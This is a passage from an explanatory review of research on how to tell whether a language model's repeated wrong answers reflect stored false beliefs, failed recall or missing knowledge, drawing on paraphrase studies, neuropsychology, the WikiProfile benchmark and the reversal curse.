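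Faghih and colleagues treat a right answer to any one wording of a question as a sign that the model knows the fact. This seems too generous, because each extra wording gives the model another chance to guess. A model that guesses correctly one time in ten would get at least one of five wordings right 41 per cent of the time. The researchers also had models reword each question before answering. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 per cent, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 per cent, because it declined to answer far less often.

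In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause other models to answer wrongly. They tested each model only on questions it had first answered correctly. On one set of simple factual questions, a single paraphrase caused an error 40 per cent of the time for Qwen2.5-3B and 10 per cent for GPT-5. With five paraphrases, at least one caused an error 87 per cent of the time for Qwen2.5-3B and 26 per cent for GPT-5.

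These figures don't describe ordinary use, because the instructions for writing paraphrases suggested double negatives, archaic language and other confusing styles. Some paraphrases may also have changed the question. The automatic judge accepted 87 per cent of the first paraphrases on one test, while people accepted 83 per cent of a sample. If one accepted paraphrase in twenty had a different meaning, that could account for much of GPT-5's errors. The study also started from right answers, so it counted only changes from right to wrong, and some of the answers that changed must have been lucky guesses.

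Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on reworded questions with the right answers. On new questions from the same source, the share it answered correctly in every wording rose from 6 to 17 per cent, while the share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 38 to 35 per cent. New knowledge should have raised both figures, so the training seems mainly to have made recall more consistent.

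### Choosing rewordings that remove the cue

Faghih and colleagues discarded any rewording if the words it shared with the original made up 80 per cent or more of the shorter version. They then used a language model to check that the same information would answer both versions, and a second program to check that each entailed the other. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed that the meaning was the same in 92 to 98 per cent of them.

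These checks ensure that a rewording keeps the meaning, but not that it removes a misleading cue. "What is the capital of Tanzania?" and "Name the city that Tanzania has as its capital" have different structures, but if the words "Tanzania" and "capital" together lead the model to answer "Dar es Salaam", both questions will get that wrong answer. We have to guess what the cue might be and write some rewordings without it. We might replace "Tanzania" with "the country that contains Mount Kilimanjaro", although this adds a step that the model could get wrong. We might also ask yes-or-no questions instead of asking for a name, with "yes" the right answer to half of them.

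For multiple-choice questions, the order of the options should change too. Althoubi cites an experiment in which shuffling the options cut majority-vote accuracy from 50 to 29 per cent, so some of the earlier agreement came from the options' positions. It also helps to keep the suspected cue in some rewordings, for comparison. If the error appears in most of those and few of the others, the cue is probably at least part of the cause.

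Earlier conversation can also act as a cue. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, chose questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings, then argued with the model until it accepted a false answer. In 46 such cases, they asked Llama 3.2 3B the question again and told it to disregard earlier claims. With the whole conversation still in the prompt, it answered correctly 16 times. When only the question and a neutral acknowledgement came before, it did so 42 times. The fact was still available, so asking again only within the same conversation would have been misleading about what the model had stored.

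The Qwen and DeepSeek models in the study didn't show a statistically reliable difference of this kind. Also, a model that fails to return to the correct answer hasn't always adopted the false one. In an earlier run with five models, 58 of 126 replies given after the full conversation were not correct, but only 20 of those 58 explicitly endorsed the false answer. Most of the other 38 hedged or declined to answer.

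### Other causes of a repeated error

Even an error that survives many rewordings has several possible explanations besides a stored false belief.

A strong word association can also make a model repeat a wrong answer. "Dar es Salaam" appears so often near "Tanzania" in text that a model might produce it for almost any question about a Tanzanian city. We can test this with questions that use similar words but ask for a different city, since a false belief about the capital shouldn't affect those answers.

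A default guess can be just as stable. Elazar and colleagues compared language models with a baseline that ignores the subject of a question and always gives the most common answer for that kind of fact. The baseline was perfectly consistent across rewordings and right 23 per cent of the time. Asking about other little-known subjects can expose such a guess, as in the first section.

Popular myths are harder to separate from beliefs, because a model that repeats a myth has stored it in some sense. Many people write that we use only ten per cent of our brains, so a model may repeat the claim when a prompt resembles a casual conversation. If the model has learned only that people say this, it should drop the claim when the prompt reads like a neurology textbook, but if it treats the claim as true, it should mostly keep making it. The low overlap between the two models' repeated errors suggests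 that widely shared myths aren't the main source of those errors, but the result is too limited to settle the question.

A wrong answer can also survive rewording because the model was trained to give it, like the censored answers of the Qwen3 models in the first section. Such answers should extend across a whole topic that the developer wanted to control, and the model may contradict them when asked indirectly. This explanation is unlikely for a wrong answer about the capital of Tanzania but a serious possibility for one about the Tiananmen protests.

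Recall may also fail in the same way each time because the same cue is present each time. *HACK* (2025) examines errors that models make despite having the relevant knowledge, and finds that 9 to 43 per cent of them are made with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) gives similar examples, in which a model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer and its answers vary little between samples. High confidence in a wrong answer therefore doesn't show whether the model lacks the correct one. If the cue is blocking recall, a sufficiently different question should produce the correct answer.

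### Asking what follows from the falsehood

If a model has stored a false belief, the falsehood should also affect its answers to other questions. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) developed a related test for right answers, checking whether a model is harder to mislead about a fact when it also gets neighbouring facts right. For each of 2,000 facts, they collected about eight neighbours, including prerequisites, consequences and facts on the same theme.

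Repetition was a poor guide to whether a model would keep its answer when misled. Qwen3-30B answered 995 questions correctly in all 30 samples, but its accuracy on them fell to 33.8 per cent when the researchers put misleading material in the prompt. How well the model knew neighbouring facts was a better guide. In the main experiments, the researchers used only questions that a model had answered correctly every time, and showed it other AI systems discussing or endorsing a wrong answer. Qwen3's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on roughly the third of facts whose neighbours it knew best, and by 29 points on roughly the third whose neighbours it knew worst.

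This supports the test for false beliefs only by analogy. A model can get facts related to a true fact right because it has read about each of them. Few texts spell out the consequences of a falsehood, so the model usually has to work them out, and it may fail even if it has stored the falsehood. But consequences that nobody has written about are the most revealing, because the model can't have copied them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses questions about causal implications and rough numerical estimates to test falsehoods that researchers deliberately introduced.

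We can apply the test to the hypothetical model that answered "Dar es Salaam" all fifty times. Some obvious follow-up questions, such as where foreign embassies in Tanzania are, don't help. Most are still in Dar es Salaam, so a model that places them there is right whatever it has stored about the capital. The questions below are better. Morogoro lies between Dar es Salaam, which is towards the sea, and Dodoma, which is inland.

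| Question | Prediction of a false belief | Prediction of another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Is Tanzania's capital on the coast? | Yes | No, if the model has stored Dodoma but the usual question blocks it |
| Is Tanzania's capital far inland? | No | Yes, if Dodoma is stored but blocked |
| Driving from Morogoro to the capital, do you head towards the sea? | Yes | No, if Dodoma is stored but blocked |
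| What is the largest Tanzanian city on Lake Victoria? | Mwanza | Dar es Salaam, if the country's name is enough to bring it out |
| What is the capital of the Gambia? | None | Serekunda, the largest city, if the model guesses by size |

The first two questions have opposite answers, so a habit of saying yes can't produce the predicted pattern. We should also check that the model places Dar es Salaam on the coast and Dodoma inland, since a model that puts Dodoma on the coast would give the same answers whichever city it treats as the capital. Each question needs a new conversation, and the model should preferably answer directly. If it first writes "The capital is Dar es Salaam", it can work out its answer from that sentence, and we learn little beyond the original answer.

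Suppose the model says that Tanzania's capital is on the coast, that it isn't far inland and that the road to it from Morogoro leads towards the sea. It also answers "Mwanza" and, for the Gambia, "Banjul", which is correct even though Banjul isn't the country's largest city. A false belief then explains the results better than the other explanations in the table. The Gambia question matters because a model that guesses by size could also guess "Dar es Salaam" as an unstated step and then place the capital on the coast. One other country isn't enough to rule this out, so we would want to ask about several more whose largest city isn't the capital.

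We would also need to test more consequences, because a model that settled arbitrarily on yes or no for each location question would match all three predictions one time in eight.

If the model instead placed the capital inland and the road away from the sea, we should conclude that it had stored something true about the capital's location, and that the usual question led it to give the wrong name. Mixed answers would be harder to interpret, because the model might have stored the falsehood but be unable to work out its consequences. We can check this by starting each question with "Suppose that Tanzania's capital is Dar es Salaam". If the model still can't answer whether the capital is on the coast, the question is too hard for it, and its earlier answer isn't evidence of what it had stored.

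## Testing whether a missed fact is stored

Asking a model what follows from its wrong answer can reveal a stored falsehood, but it may not show whether the model also stores the right answer. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects the mind, have long faced a similar question. A patient who can't say what a camel is may have lost that knowledge, or may still have it but be unable to recall it.

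### Lost knowledge and blocked access

In 1979 the neuropsychologists Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice proposed using a patient's pattern of successes and failures to distinguish lost knowledge from blocked access. The table lists four of the signs that researchers look for.

| What the researcher does | If the knowledge is lost | If access is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the same items again | The patient fails on the same ones | The patient fails on different ones |
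| Gives a cue, such as the first sound of a name | Little help | Often brings out the answer |
| Compares common and rare words | Rare words are much harder | Frequency matters less |
| Leaves more time between trials | Little effect | The patient does better |

A patient who has lost a stored fact will miss it every time, whereas one who still has it but can't retrieve it reliably will recall it on some attempts and not others. When stored knowledge decays, details also tend to be lost before general knowledge, so a patient may know that a camel is an animal but not which animal it is.

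Warrington and Shallice (1984), in *Category Specific Semantic Impairments*, used these signs to study people recovering from a brain infection. One of them, a 23-year-old electronics student, tried to identify 40 drawings twice on the same day and got 68 per cent right each time. The consistency statistic they report implies that his two results matched for 36 of the 40 drawings. If his two attempts had been unrelated, about 22 would have matched. Warrington and Shallice concluded that he had lost much of his knowledge of the things he failed to identify.

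When a patient consistently fails to name a picture, it is a sign of lost knowledge and doesn't suggest that the patient has stored something false. Van Scherpenberg, Savage and colleagues (2018), in *The relationship between response consistency in picture naming and storage impairment*, tested ten people with a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words mean. Over three sessions, each person was very consistent in which pictures they named correctly, but less consistent in the kind of error they made. Someone who has lost the details of a camel might call it a horse in one session and say nothing in the next, but someone who believed it was a horse should say "horse" every time. With a language model, we need to record both whether it fails on the same questions and whether it gives the same wrong answers.

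Clinicians check whether a cue helps and whether the person fails consistently across tasks. In *The semantic storage loss score*, a person who can't name a picture of an ostrich hears the first two sounds, "os". If that doesn't help, and the person also can't match the word to the picture, they have probably lost their knowledge of ostriches. *Modeling the Mental Lexicon as Part of Long-Term and Working Memory* notes that a cue may also fail because the person never learned the word. With a language model, this explanation is more likely.

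A correct answer after a cue is weaker evidence that the person had stored the fact than it seems, because few animal names begin with "os" and the person may have guessed. Experiments that give a language model the first token of an answer, like those in the first section, have the same weakness.

### Why the signs need a theory

The psychologists Brenda Rapp and Alfonso Caramazza objected in 1993 that we can't use these signs without first assuming a theory of how the mind stores and retrieves knowledge. They also found the evidence from patients far from compelling.

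Suppose brain damage weakens a stored entry without erasing it, and the patient can retrieve it only when it is active enough. The patient will succeed on some days and fail on others, which looks like blocked access even though the damage is to the store. If the damage instead permanently cuts the route to an intact entry, the patient will fail on that item every time, as if the knowledge were gone.

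Warrington and Shallice found that whether the student recognised a drawing was only weakly related to whether he could define the spoken name of the same object. They inferred that people have separate stores of knowledge for pictures and for words, and that his infection had damaged both. The result could also mean that his access to the knowledge was blocked, since he seemed to know some things when asked in one way but not in another.

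Later researchers started from explicit theories. *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* (Rogers, Patterson and colleagues, 2015) compared semantic dementia, which erodes knowledge, with semantic aphasia, in which a stroke damages the control processes that select what is relevant. Earlier studies had found that people with semantic dementia tend to fail on the same items across tests, get little help from cues and have much more trouble with rare words. People with semantic aphasia vary more, benefit from good cues and are easily misled by bad ones. Word frequency often has little effect on them. *The contribution of executive control to semantic cognition* suggests this may be because common words have more associations to choose between.

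So the signs do tend to occur together. But the same theory predicts some overlap, because in simulations both kinds of damage make it harder to retrieve the details that distinguish similar things, especially unfamiliar ones. A frequency effect alone therefore can't show which kind of damage a patient has. *Concepts, Control, and Context* partly answers Rapp and Caramazza's objection with a computer model in which damage to stored knowledge and damage to control led to different patterns of error, which matched those in the two groups of patients.

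Access to stored knowledge can fail in different ways. Thompson, Robson and colleagues (2015), in *Varieties of semantic ‘access’ deficit in Wernicke’s aphasia and semantic aphasia*, repeatedly tested patients on a small set of related items, so that the right answer in one trial became a distractor in another. People with Wernicke's aphasia, who have particular trouble understanding speech, had difficulty activating concepts, and repetition helped them at first. People with semantic aphasia had difficulty choosing between concepts. They started well but got worse as earlier answers competed with the right one.

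The same patient can also have lost some knowledge and have trouble accessing the rest. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* reports on three people who had lost their knowledge of some items but not others. They named the remaining items much less accurately when photographs appeared for 20 milliseconds instead of 300. The photographs may have been hard to see at that speed, although people with Alzheimer's disease were less affected. If both problems can occur in one person, it makes sense to diagnose each item separately.

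### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues took this approach with language models. They built WikiProfile, a test with ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They used Gemini-2.5-Pro to choose the facts and write the questions, and web search to help remove any fact whose questions had more than one possible answer.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again.

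| Task | What the model sees | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The article's opening, up to "along with bassist" | Bobby Paterson |
| Question in context | The same passage, then a question asking for the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question, in two wordings | A question that names the band and asks for the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse question, in two wordings | A question that names the bassist and asks for the band | Love and Money |
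| Multiple choice, in four versions | Each direct or reverse question, with four options | As above |

Each model answered every question eight times at a temperature of 1. Another model marked the answers, and each question received a grade:

g = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers)

Answers that were partly right or impossible to judge didn't count. The model passed a question if g was above 0.5, which means at least five right answers if all eight counted.

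Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two tasks that include the passage. The passage resembles the text from which the model probably learned the fact, so it should be a strong cue. They turned reasoning off for these tasks to stop the model from working out the answer in writing. They count a fact as known if the model passes all four direct and reverse questions without the passage. The multiple-choice questions don't count toward either classification.

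They tested the four questions with and without reasoning, which gives five profiles.

| Profile | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | yes or no |
| Recall with reasoning | yes | no | yes |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |

For fewer than 0.5 per cent of the facts, a model knew the fact without reasoning but failed both encoding tasks. The researchers attributed this to noise.

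### Most facts stored, many not recalled

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models and collected about 4.5 million answers. The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile for four of the models.

| Profile | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with reasoning | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
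| Inference without encoding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

The strongest models encoded nearly all the facts, but they couldn't always recall them directly. The facts that a model encoded but couldn't recall directly made up 26 per cent of all the facts for Gemini-3-Pro and 34 per cent for GPT-5. We got these figures by adding the rows for recall with reasoning and recall failure.

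The Gemma3 models are useful for studying size because they belong to one family. Encoding failures fell from 85 per cent of facts in the smallest model to 23 per cent in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13 to 32 per cent. A model can have a recall failure only with a fact it has encoded, and the largest model had encoded far more facts. Among encoded facts, the smallest model recalled 6 per cent directly and the largest 47 per cent. Recall therefore improved a great deal with size in this family, although Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more but don't necessarily recall better.

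Popularity affected Gemini-3-Pro's recall of facts more than its encoding of them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. The model encoded 99.5 per cent of the popular facts and 94.5 per cent of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular ones but only 63.3 per cent of the rare ones. Most of its errors on rare facts were therefore failures of recall.

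A model that encodes nearly every fact can show only a small gap in encoding rates between popular and rare facts, so a small gap doesn't mean that popularity matters less for storage than for recall. Gemini-3-Pro failed to encode rare facts 11 times as often as popular ones, while its recall failures were only 2.4 times as common for rare facts as for popular ones.

The strong effect of popularity also raises Rapp and Caramazza's objection again. Neuropsychologists would take such an effect as a sign of damaged storage, whereas Calderon and colleagues attribute it to recall, because the model could produce the rare facts when it was given the passage. Both could be partly right. A model may have stored a rare fact so weakly that it needs about a hundred words of context to produce it. The encoding test classifies each fact only as stored or not stored, so it doesn't measure how strongly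 the model has stored it.

The wording of the questions seemed to have no effect. The researchers compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's phrasing with questions in everyday language. They ran 104 statistical tests, covering all 13 models with and without reasoning, and none showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

The WikiProfile result shows that everyday phrasing is no harder on average, but it doesn't show that a model which passes one wording will pass the other. The researchers compared overall success rates, where gains and losses can cancel out, as happened when Faghih and colleagues reworded questions for GPT-4.1. The result is therefore consistent with the last section's evidence that rewording changes answers.

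As mentioned in the first section, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that models couldn't recall directly. That range is for models trained to reason, which recovered less than 20 per cent of the facts they hadn't encoded when they reasoned. If these models had mainly been deducing answers from other facts, we might expect the two figures to be closer. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't decisive, because a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to deduce it.

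Reasoning may help by producing more varied guesses, one of which may be right, but this can't be the whole explanation for the models trained to reason. With reasoning, they also got nearly all eight answers right on more questions. Most of the Gemma3 models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, became more likely to give at least one right answer but were consistently right on fewer questions.

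Reasoning raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. But there were more rare facts to recover. Of the facts the model had failed to recall directly, reasoning recovered about 55 per cent of the rare ones and 73 per cent of the popular ones.

Some of these recoveries must be due to chance. A model that answers a question correctly half the time will usually fail the first test, but it has a 36 per cent chance of passing a second one. Repeating the test without reasoning would show how many facts come back by chance alone.

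### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

It isn't obvious why reasoning should help a model remember who played bass in a band. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall*, using three models in which reasoning can be turned on or off. They drew up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 questions, most of which asked for a single fact.

With reasoning on, the models were more likely to give at least one right answer, no matter how many answers the researchers sampled. In one case, the share of questions with at least one right answer nearly doubled. This measure gives credit for lucky guesses, as it did with Faghih and colleagues' rewordings. Accuracy on single answers also rose, which is better evidence that reasoning helps recall.

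Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the content of the reasoning matters by replacing it with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Gemini-2.5-Flash answered 20.6 per cent of one set of questions correctly without reasoning and 26.2 per cent with the filler. On the other set, its accuracy rose from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the benefit didn't come just from switching the model into its reasoning mode. A model does more computation for every extra token, and apparently can use it to search for an answer even if the tokens are meaningless. On one set of questions, performance fell once the filler went beyond about 2,000 tokens.

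Elsewhere in the study, ordinary reasoning scored 27.9 and 56.9 per cent on the same two sets. If these figures are comparable, filler produced more than three-quarters of the improvement that reasoning did when the model gave a single answer. The content of the reasoning mattered more when the researchers sampled many answers, and filler never did as well as real reasoning in that case.

The useful part of the model's reasoning seems to be the related facts it mentions. Gekhman and colleagues listed these facts and removed any statement that gave away the answer. They then turned reasoning off and put the list in the prompt. The model did considerably better with the list than with filler of about the same length. The researchers compare this with priming in people, where thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall.

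For example, the model was asked for the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With filler, it named the seventh king. When the prompt included facts about the first nine kings, it correctly answered "Birendra". This may not be priming in the usual sense, because given the ninth king's name, the model only needs to recall who came next, which is easier than recalling who came tenth.

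False facts in a model's own reasoning can also lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in each piece of reasoning with a web search. On the first set of questions, final answers were right 41.4 per cent of the time when all the facts were correct and 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent.

Hard questions could account for much of this difference, because they may lead to both false facts and wrong answers. To control for difficulty, the researchers plotted the success rate of reasoning with false facts against that of reasoning without them on the same question. If false facts made no difference, the fitted lines should have a slope of 1, but their slopes were 0.84 and 0.86. However, some of the rates came from as few as ten answers, and random error in them would also flatten the lines. The slopes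 are therefore weak evidence that false facts have an effect, though such an effect is plausible.

A model may also fail to recall a fact because it reasons badly. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that, by default, reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they could, and that training can improve their recall. With a better prompt or better training, models might therefore recall some of the facts that Calderon and colleagues count as recall failures even with reasoning.

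### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

The stricter standard for knowing a fact than for encoding it could produce a gap even if the passage made no difference at all.

Suppose that a model passes each question for 93 per cent of the facts, with or without the passage, and that passing one question makes it no more likely to pass another. Then

encoded = 1 − 0.07 × 0.07 = 99.5 per cent
known = 0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93 = 74.8 per cent

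About 25 per cent of the facts would count as encoded but not known, which is close to the figure for Gemini-3-Pro.

In practice, a model's results on different questions about the same fact are related, because an obscure fact tends to be hard however we ask about it. This makes the artificial gap smaller. If the model failed every question about the same 7 per cent of facts, the gap would disappear.

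The real results fall between these extremes. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83 per cent of the facts it had encoded, but all four questions for only 65 per cent, because the reverse ones were harder. So about half of its apparent recall problem comes from also requiring the reverse questions. Whether that requirement is fair depends on what we mean by knowing a fact. A model that can name the bassist of Love and Money, but can't name the band from the bassist, has recalled the fact in one direction.

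Random sampling can also widen the gap between encoding and knowing. A model that answers each question correctly 70 per cent of the time has an 81 per cent chance of getting at least five of eight sampled answers to a question right. The test would then classify the fact as encoded 96 per cent of the time but as known only 42 per cent of the time.

Calderon and colleagues address this last problem well by repeating the analysis with a threshold of 0.99, so that a single wrong answer failed a question. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts. A model that was right only 70 per cent of the time would almost never have passed, so these models must usually be very reliable when they have the passage.

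The scoring rule probably exaggerates the gap but is unlikely to have created all of it. A fairer measure would compare the question in context with the matching direct question, because the wording is nearly the same and only the passage differs. Requiring one pass on each would show how much the passage helps.

### Could the model infer the answer from the passage?

Even if the passage helps a great deal, the model may be using it to work out the answer instead of recalling it. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the model that chose facts for the test to reject any that were easy to guess. For example, it was told to reject "South Africa" as the missing words in "Airlink is based in Johannesburg, …", because anyone who knows where Johannesburg is could fill them in.

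Such a rule is hard to apply strictly. The same instructions list "banana plants" as an excellent choice in a passage that begins by describing Panama disease as "a plant disease that infects …". A model that had never read about the disease might still guess bananas from the word "Panama". Turning reasoning off doesn't prevent such a guess, because the model can make it without writing anything down.

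The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14 per cent of the facts, so most of the answers can't be obvious from the passage alone. But a larger model knows more about the world and is better at guessing from the passage. Some answers are also much easier to guess than others. A model might guess a country or a profession, but it would be very hard to work out the name "Bobby Paterson" without having stored something about him.

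We could estimate how often a model guesses correctly by testing it on passages about events that happened after its training ended. The model can't have stored those facts, so any correct completions must come from inference or luck. If it completed 20 per cent of these passages correctly, we should be wary of an encoding rate of 95 per cent, which would be much more convincing if it completed almost none. The facts in the new passages would have to be as hard to guess as those in the old ones.

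### A false entry or an empty one

Calderon and colleagues didn't consider which wrong answer a model gave, so none of the five profiles can distinguish a stored falsehood from missing knowledge.

Passing the encoding test doesn't rule out a false belief either. A model may have learned from an encyclopedia that Tanzania's capital is Dodoma, and from many older texts that it is Dar es Salaam. It could then complete the encyclopedia passage correctly but give the false answer to every ordinary question. WikiProfile would count this as a recall failure. The model does fail to recall the true answer, but it fails because a stored falsehood overrides it.

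We can narrow down the cause by combining the encoding test with the earlier measures of repeated error. The table applies to a model that usually fails the direct questions.

| | It gives the same wrong answer almost every time | Its wrong answers vary |
|---|---|---|
| **It passes with the passage** | Truth stored, but a false belief, a misleading cue or a trained habit wins | Truth probably stored but hard to recall |
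| **It fails with the passage** | Possible false belief or default guess | Probably missing knowledge |

The answers that Calderon and colleagues collected could be sorted this way without any new questions. Without reasoning, each model gave 32 answers per fact that should all name the same thing: eight to each of the two tasks with the passage and eight to each of the two direct questions. Where one wrong answer dominates, researchers could then ask the model about that answer's consequences.

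The test might not find many stored falsehoods, because it uses single details from Wikipedia articles, and few people have written anything false about details such as who played bass in Love and Money. A test designed to find stored falsehoods would need more facts that people often get wrong, such as those involving popular myths, outdated records and capitals that have moved.

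## Questions that fail only in reverse

In a reversal failure, a model can answer a question in the direction it learned a fact but not in the opposite direction. It might name Dodoma as the capital of Tanzania but fail to say which country has Dodoma as its capital. These errors follow a clear pattern, but a model can make them without having stored anything false.

### Facts learned in one order

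For *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented facts about fictional people, so that the facts could not already be in any model's training data. Some facts put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others put the description first, mentioning the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" before naming Uriah Hawthorne. Each kind had 30 facts, and each fact had 30 wordings that kept the same order. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences and then tested it with new wordings in both directions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the largest version.

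| Order in training | Same order in the question | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The score of 50 per cent is partly due to the requirement for an exact match, which is harder to achieve with a description than with a name.

Berglund and colleagues found no sign that their models had learned even a weak reverse link. A link too weak to produce the right name should still make that name more probable than a random one when the model reads the description. They compared the two probabilities in 12 training runs and found no significant difference. In 11 of the 12, the right name was slightly less probable on average.

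The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. Given the statement and three worked examples, every version of GPT-3 scored between 97 and 100 per cent. Language models also learn both directions if the training text contains both. Berglund and colleagues didn't test this, but Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*. They trained small models from scratch on invented people whose jobs appeared in both orders, as in "A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A". Accuracy was nearly identical in the two directions.

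Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It named the parents of 1,000 celebrities correctly 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When the researchers asked it to name each parent's child, it succeeded 33 per cent of the time. The second figure covers only pairs where GPT-4 had already named the parent, so on those pairs it scored 100 per cent in one direction and 33 per cent in the other.

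This experiment is less conclusive than the first, since nobody outside OpenAI knows in which orders GPT-4's training text stated the facts. GPT-4 may also have been trained to avoid questions about private individuals. But Llama-1 models without such training were still much better at naming the parent than the child.

### A systematic error without a false belief

GPT-4's failures in reverse were consistent rather than random. The researchers asked for each child ten times and counted the question as passed if any reply was right. GPT-4 passed 33 per cent of the questions, and its average accuracy was apparently 28 per cent. If every question had had the same 28 per cent chance of success on each try, GPT-4 would have passed about 96 per cent of them. Instead, it was usually right on about a third of the questions and failed all ten times on the rest.

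Resampling would therefore have made these errors look like false beliefs or missing knowledge. Asking in the other direction shows that the model has stored something true about the same pair. Suppose a model correctly names Dodoma as Tanzania's capital but, when asked which country has Dodoma as its capital, always answers "Kenya". If it believed that, it should also answer "Dodoma" when asked for Kenya's capital. If it answers "Nairobi" instead, the error doesn't carry over to its other answers, and we have no reason to call it a belief.

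There is little evidence on whether wrong answers to reverse questions usually repeat, as they do in this example. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved that a simplified one-layer model trained in one direction gives every candidate name the same score in reverse, so its answers should vary when we sample them. A real model's scores are not so even, and at temperature zero a tiny difference between two names could make the model give the same one every time.

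Wrong answers may also come from a learned shortcut. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 100 invented married couples, with sentences that identified Alice's husband as Bob. They added statements that seem to contain no new information, such as that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice. The share of reverse questions answered correctly rose from almost zero to about 50 per cent. But the model also learned to copy whatever name came after "wife", so when asked for Bob's wife, it would answer "Bob". It did this nearly every time very early in training. The rate fell to about 10 per cent within 200 steps and then slowly rose again. This error is highly systematic, but it is not evidence that the model has stored the falsehood that Bob is married to himself.

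In another of Berglund and colleagues' experiments, models learned instructions about how to answer particular questions. When the instructions put the answer before the question, the models scored below 7 per cent. They still did better than if they had picked a learned answer at random, and the researchers attribute this to the models choosing learned answers on a related topic. So some wrong answers are probably guesses based on the question's topic.

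Some reverse failures may instead be refusals. Berglund and colleagues allowed GPT-4 to reply "I don't know" but did not report how often it did. In the WikiProfile test, partly right, evasive and other ungradable replies together made up less than 5 per cent of all replies, and most failures were definite wrong answers. Calderon and colleagues could group these failures by the wrong answer given, as the last section suggested for the direct questions.

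### Reverse questions about Wikipedia facts

WikiProfile's direct questions follow the order of the Wikipedia article, and its reverse questions reverse that order. GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded and the reverse questions for 74 per cent. Of the 13 models, all but Gemini-2.5-Flash did worse on the reverse questions.

The gap disappeared when the models could choose from four options. Nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Reasoning also nearly closed the gap on open questions. It raised GPT-5's score by 12 points on direct questions and 19 points on reverse ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2.

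Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse. They argue that a model with no reverse link should struggle with reverse questions in any format.

A competing explanation is that a model stores each direction of a fact separately. GPT-5 would then answer most reverse questions correctly because its training data includes many of these facts in both orders, and it would fail where the data includes only one. This would also explain why the gap between its forward and reverse accuracy is so much smaller than in the experiments with invented facts.

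Comparing the two directions fact by fact gives this reading some support. As the last section reported, GPT-5 passed all four questions for about 65 per cent of the facts it had encoded. If the results in the two directions were independent, we would expect about 61 per cent (0.829 × 0.74). The results are therefore only weakly related, as they might be if the entries were separate. But a single entry with two unreliable routes to it could produce the same figures.

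The benefit of reasoning doesn't settle the question either. A model asked to name Bobby Paterson's band can list Scottish bands of the period and recall the members of each, reaching "Love and Money" using only facts in the direction it learned. Researchers could look for such lists in the model's written reasoning, although a model may do some of the search without writing it down.

### Why order matters in training

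A standard language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it, so the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne composed Abyssal Melodies" trains it to predict the title from the name but not the name from the title. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) showed in simplified models that when a pair appears in only one order, training hardly changes the weights for the reverse order.

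Another possible explanation is that models haven't learned how relations such as "father" and "son" correspond. Zhu and colleagues designed an experiment to separate this from the effect of order. They trained models on text about many invented families, with relations stated both ways round. For 500 further families, the text gave only one version, such as "A is the father of B". The researchers could then ask the models two kinds of question.

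| Question | Was the fact in the text? | Order | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the son of A? | No, but it follows | As in training | Above 95% |
| Who is the father of B? | Yes | Reversed | About 50% |

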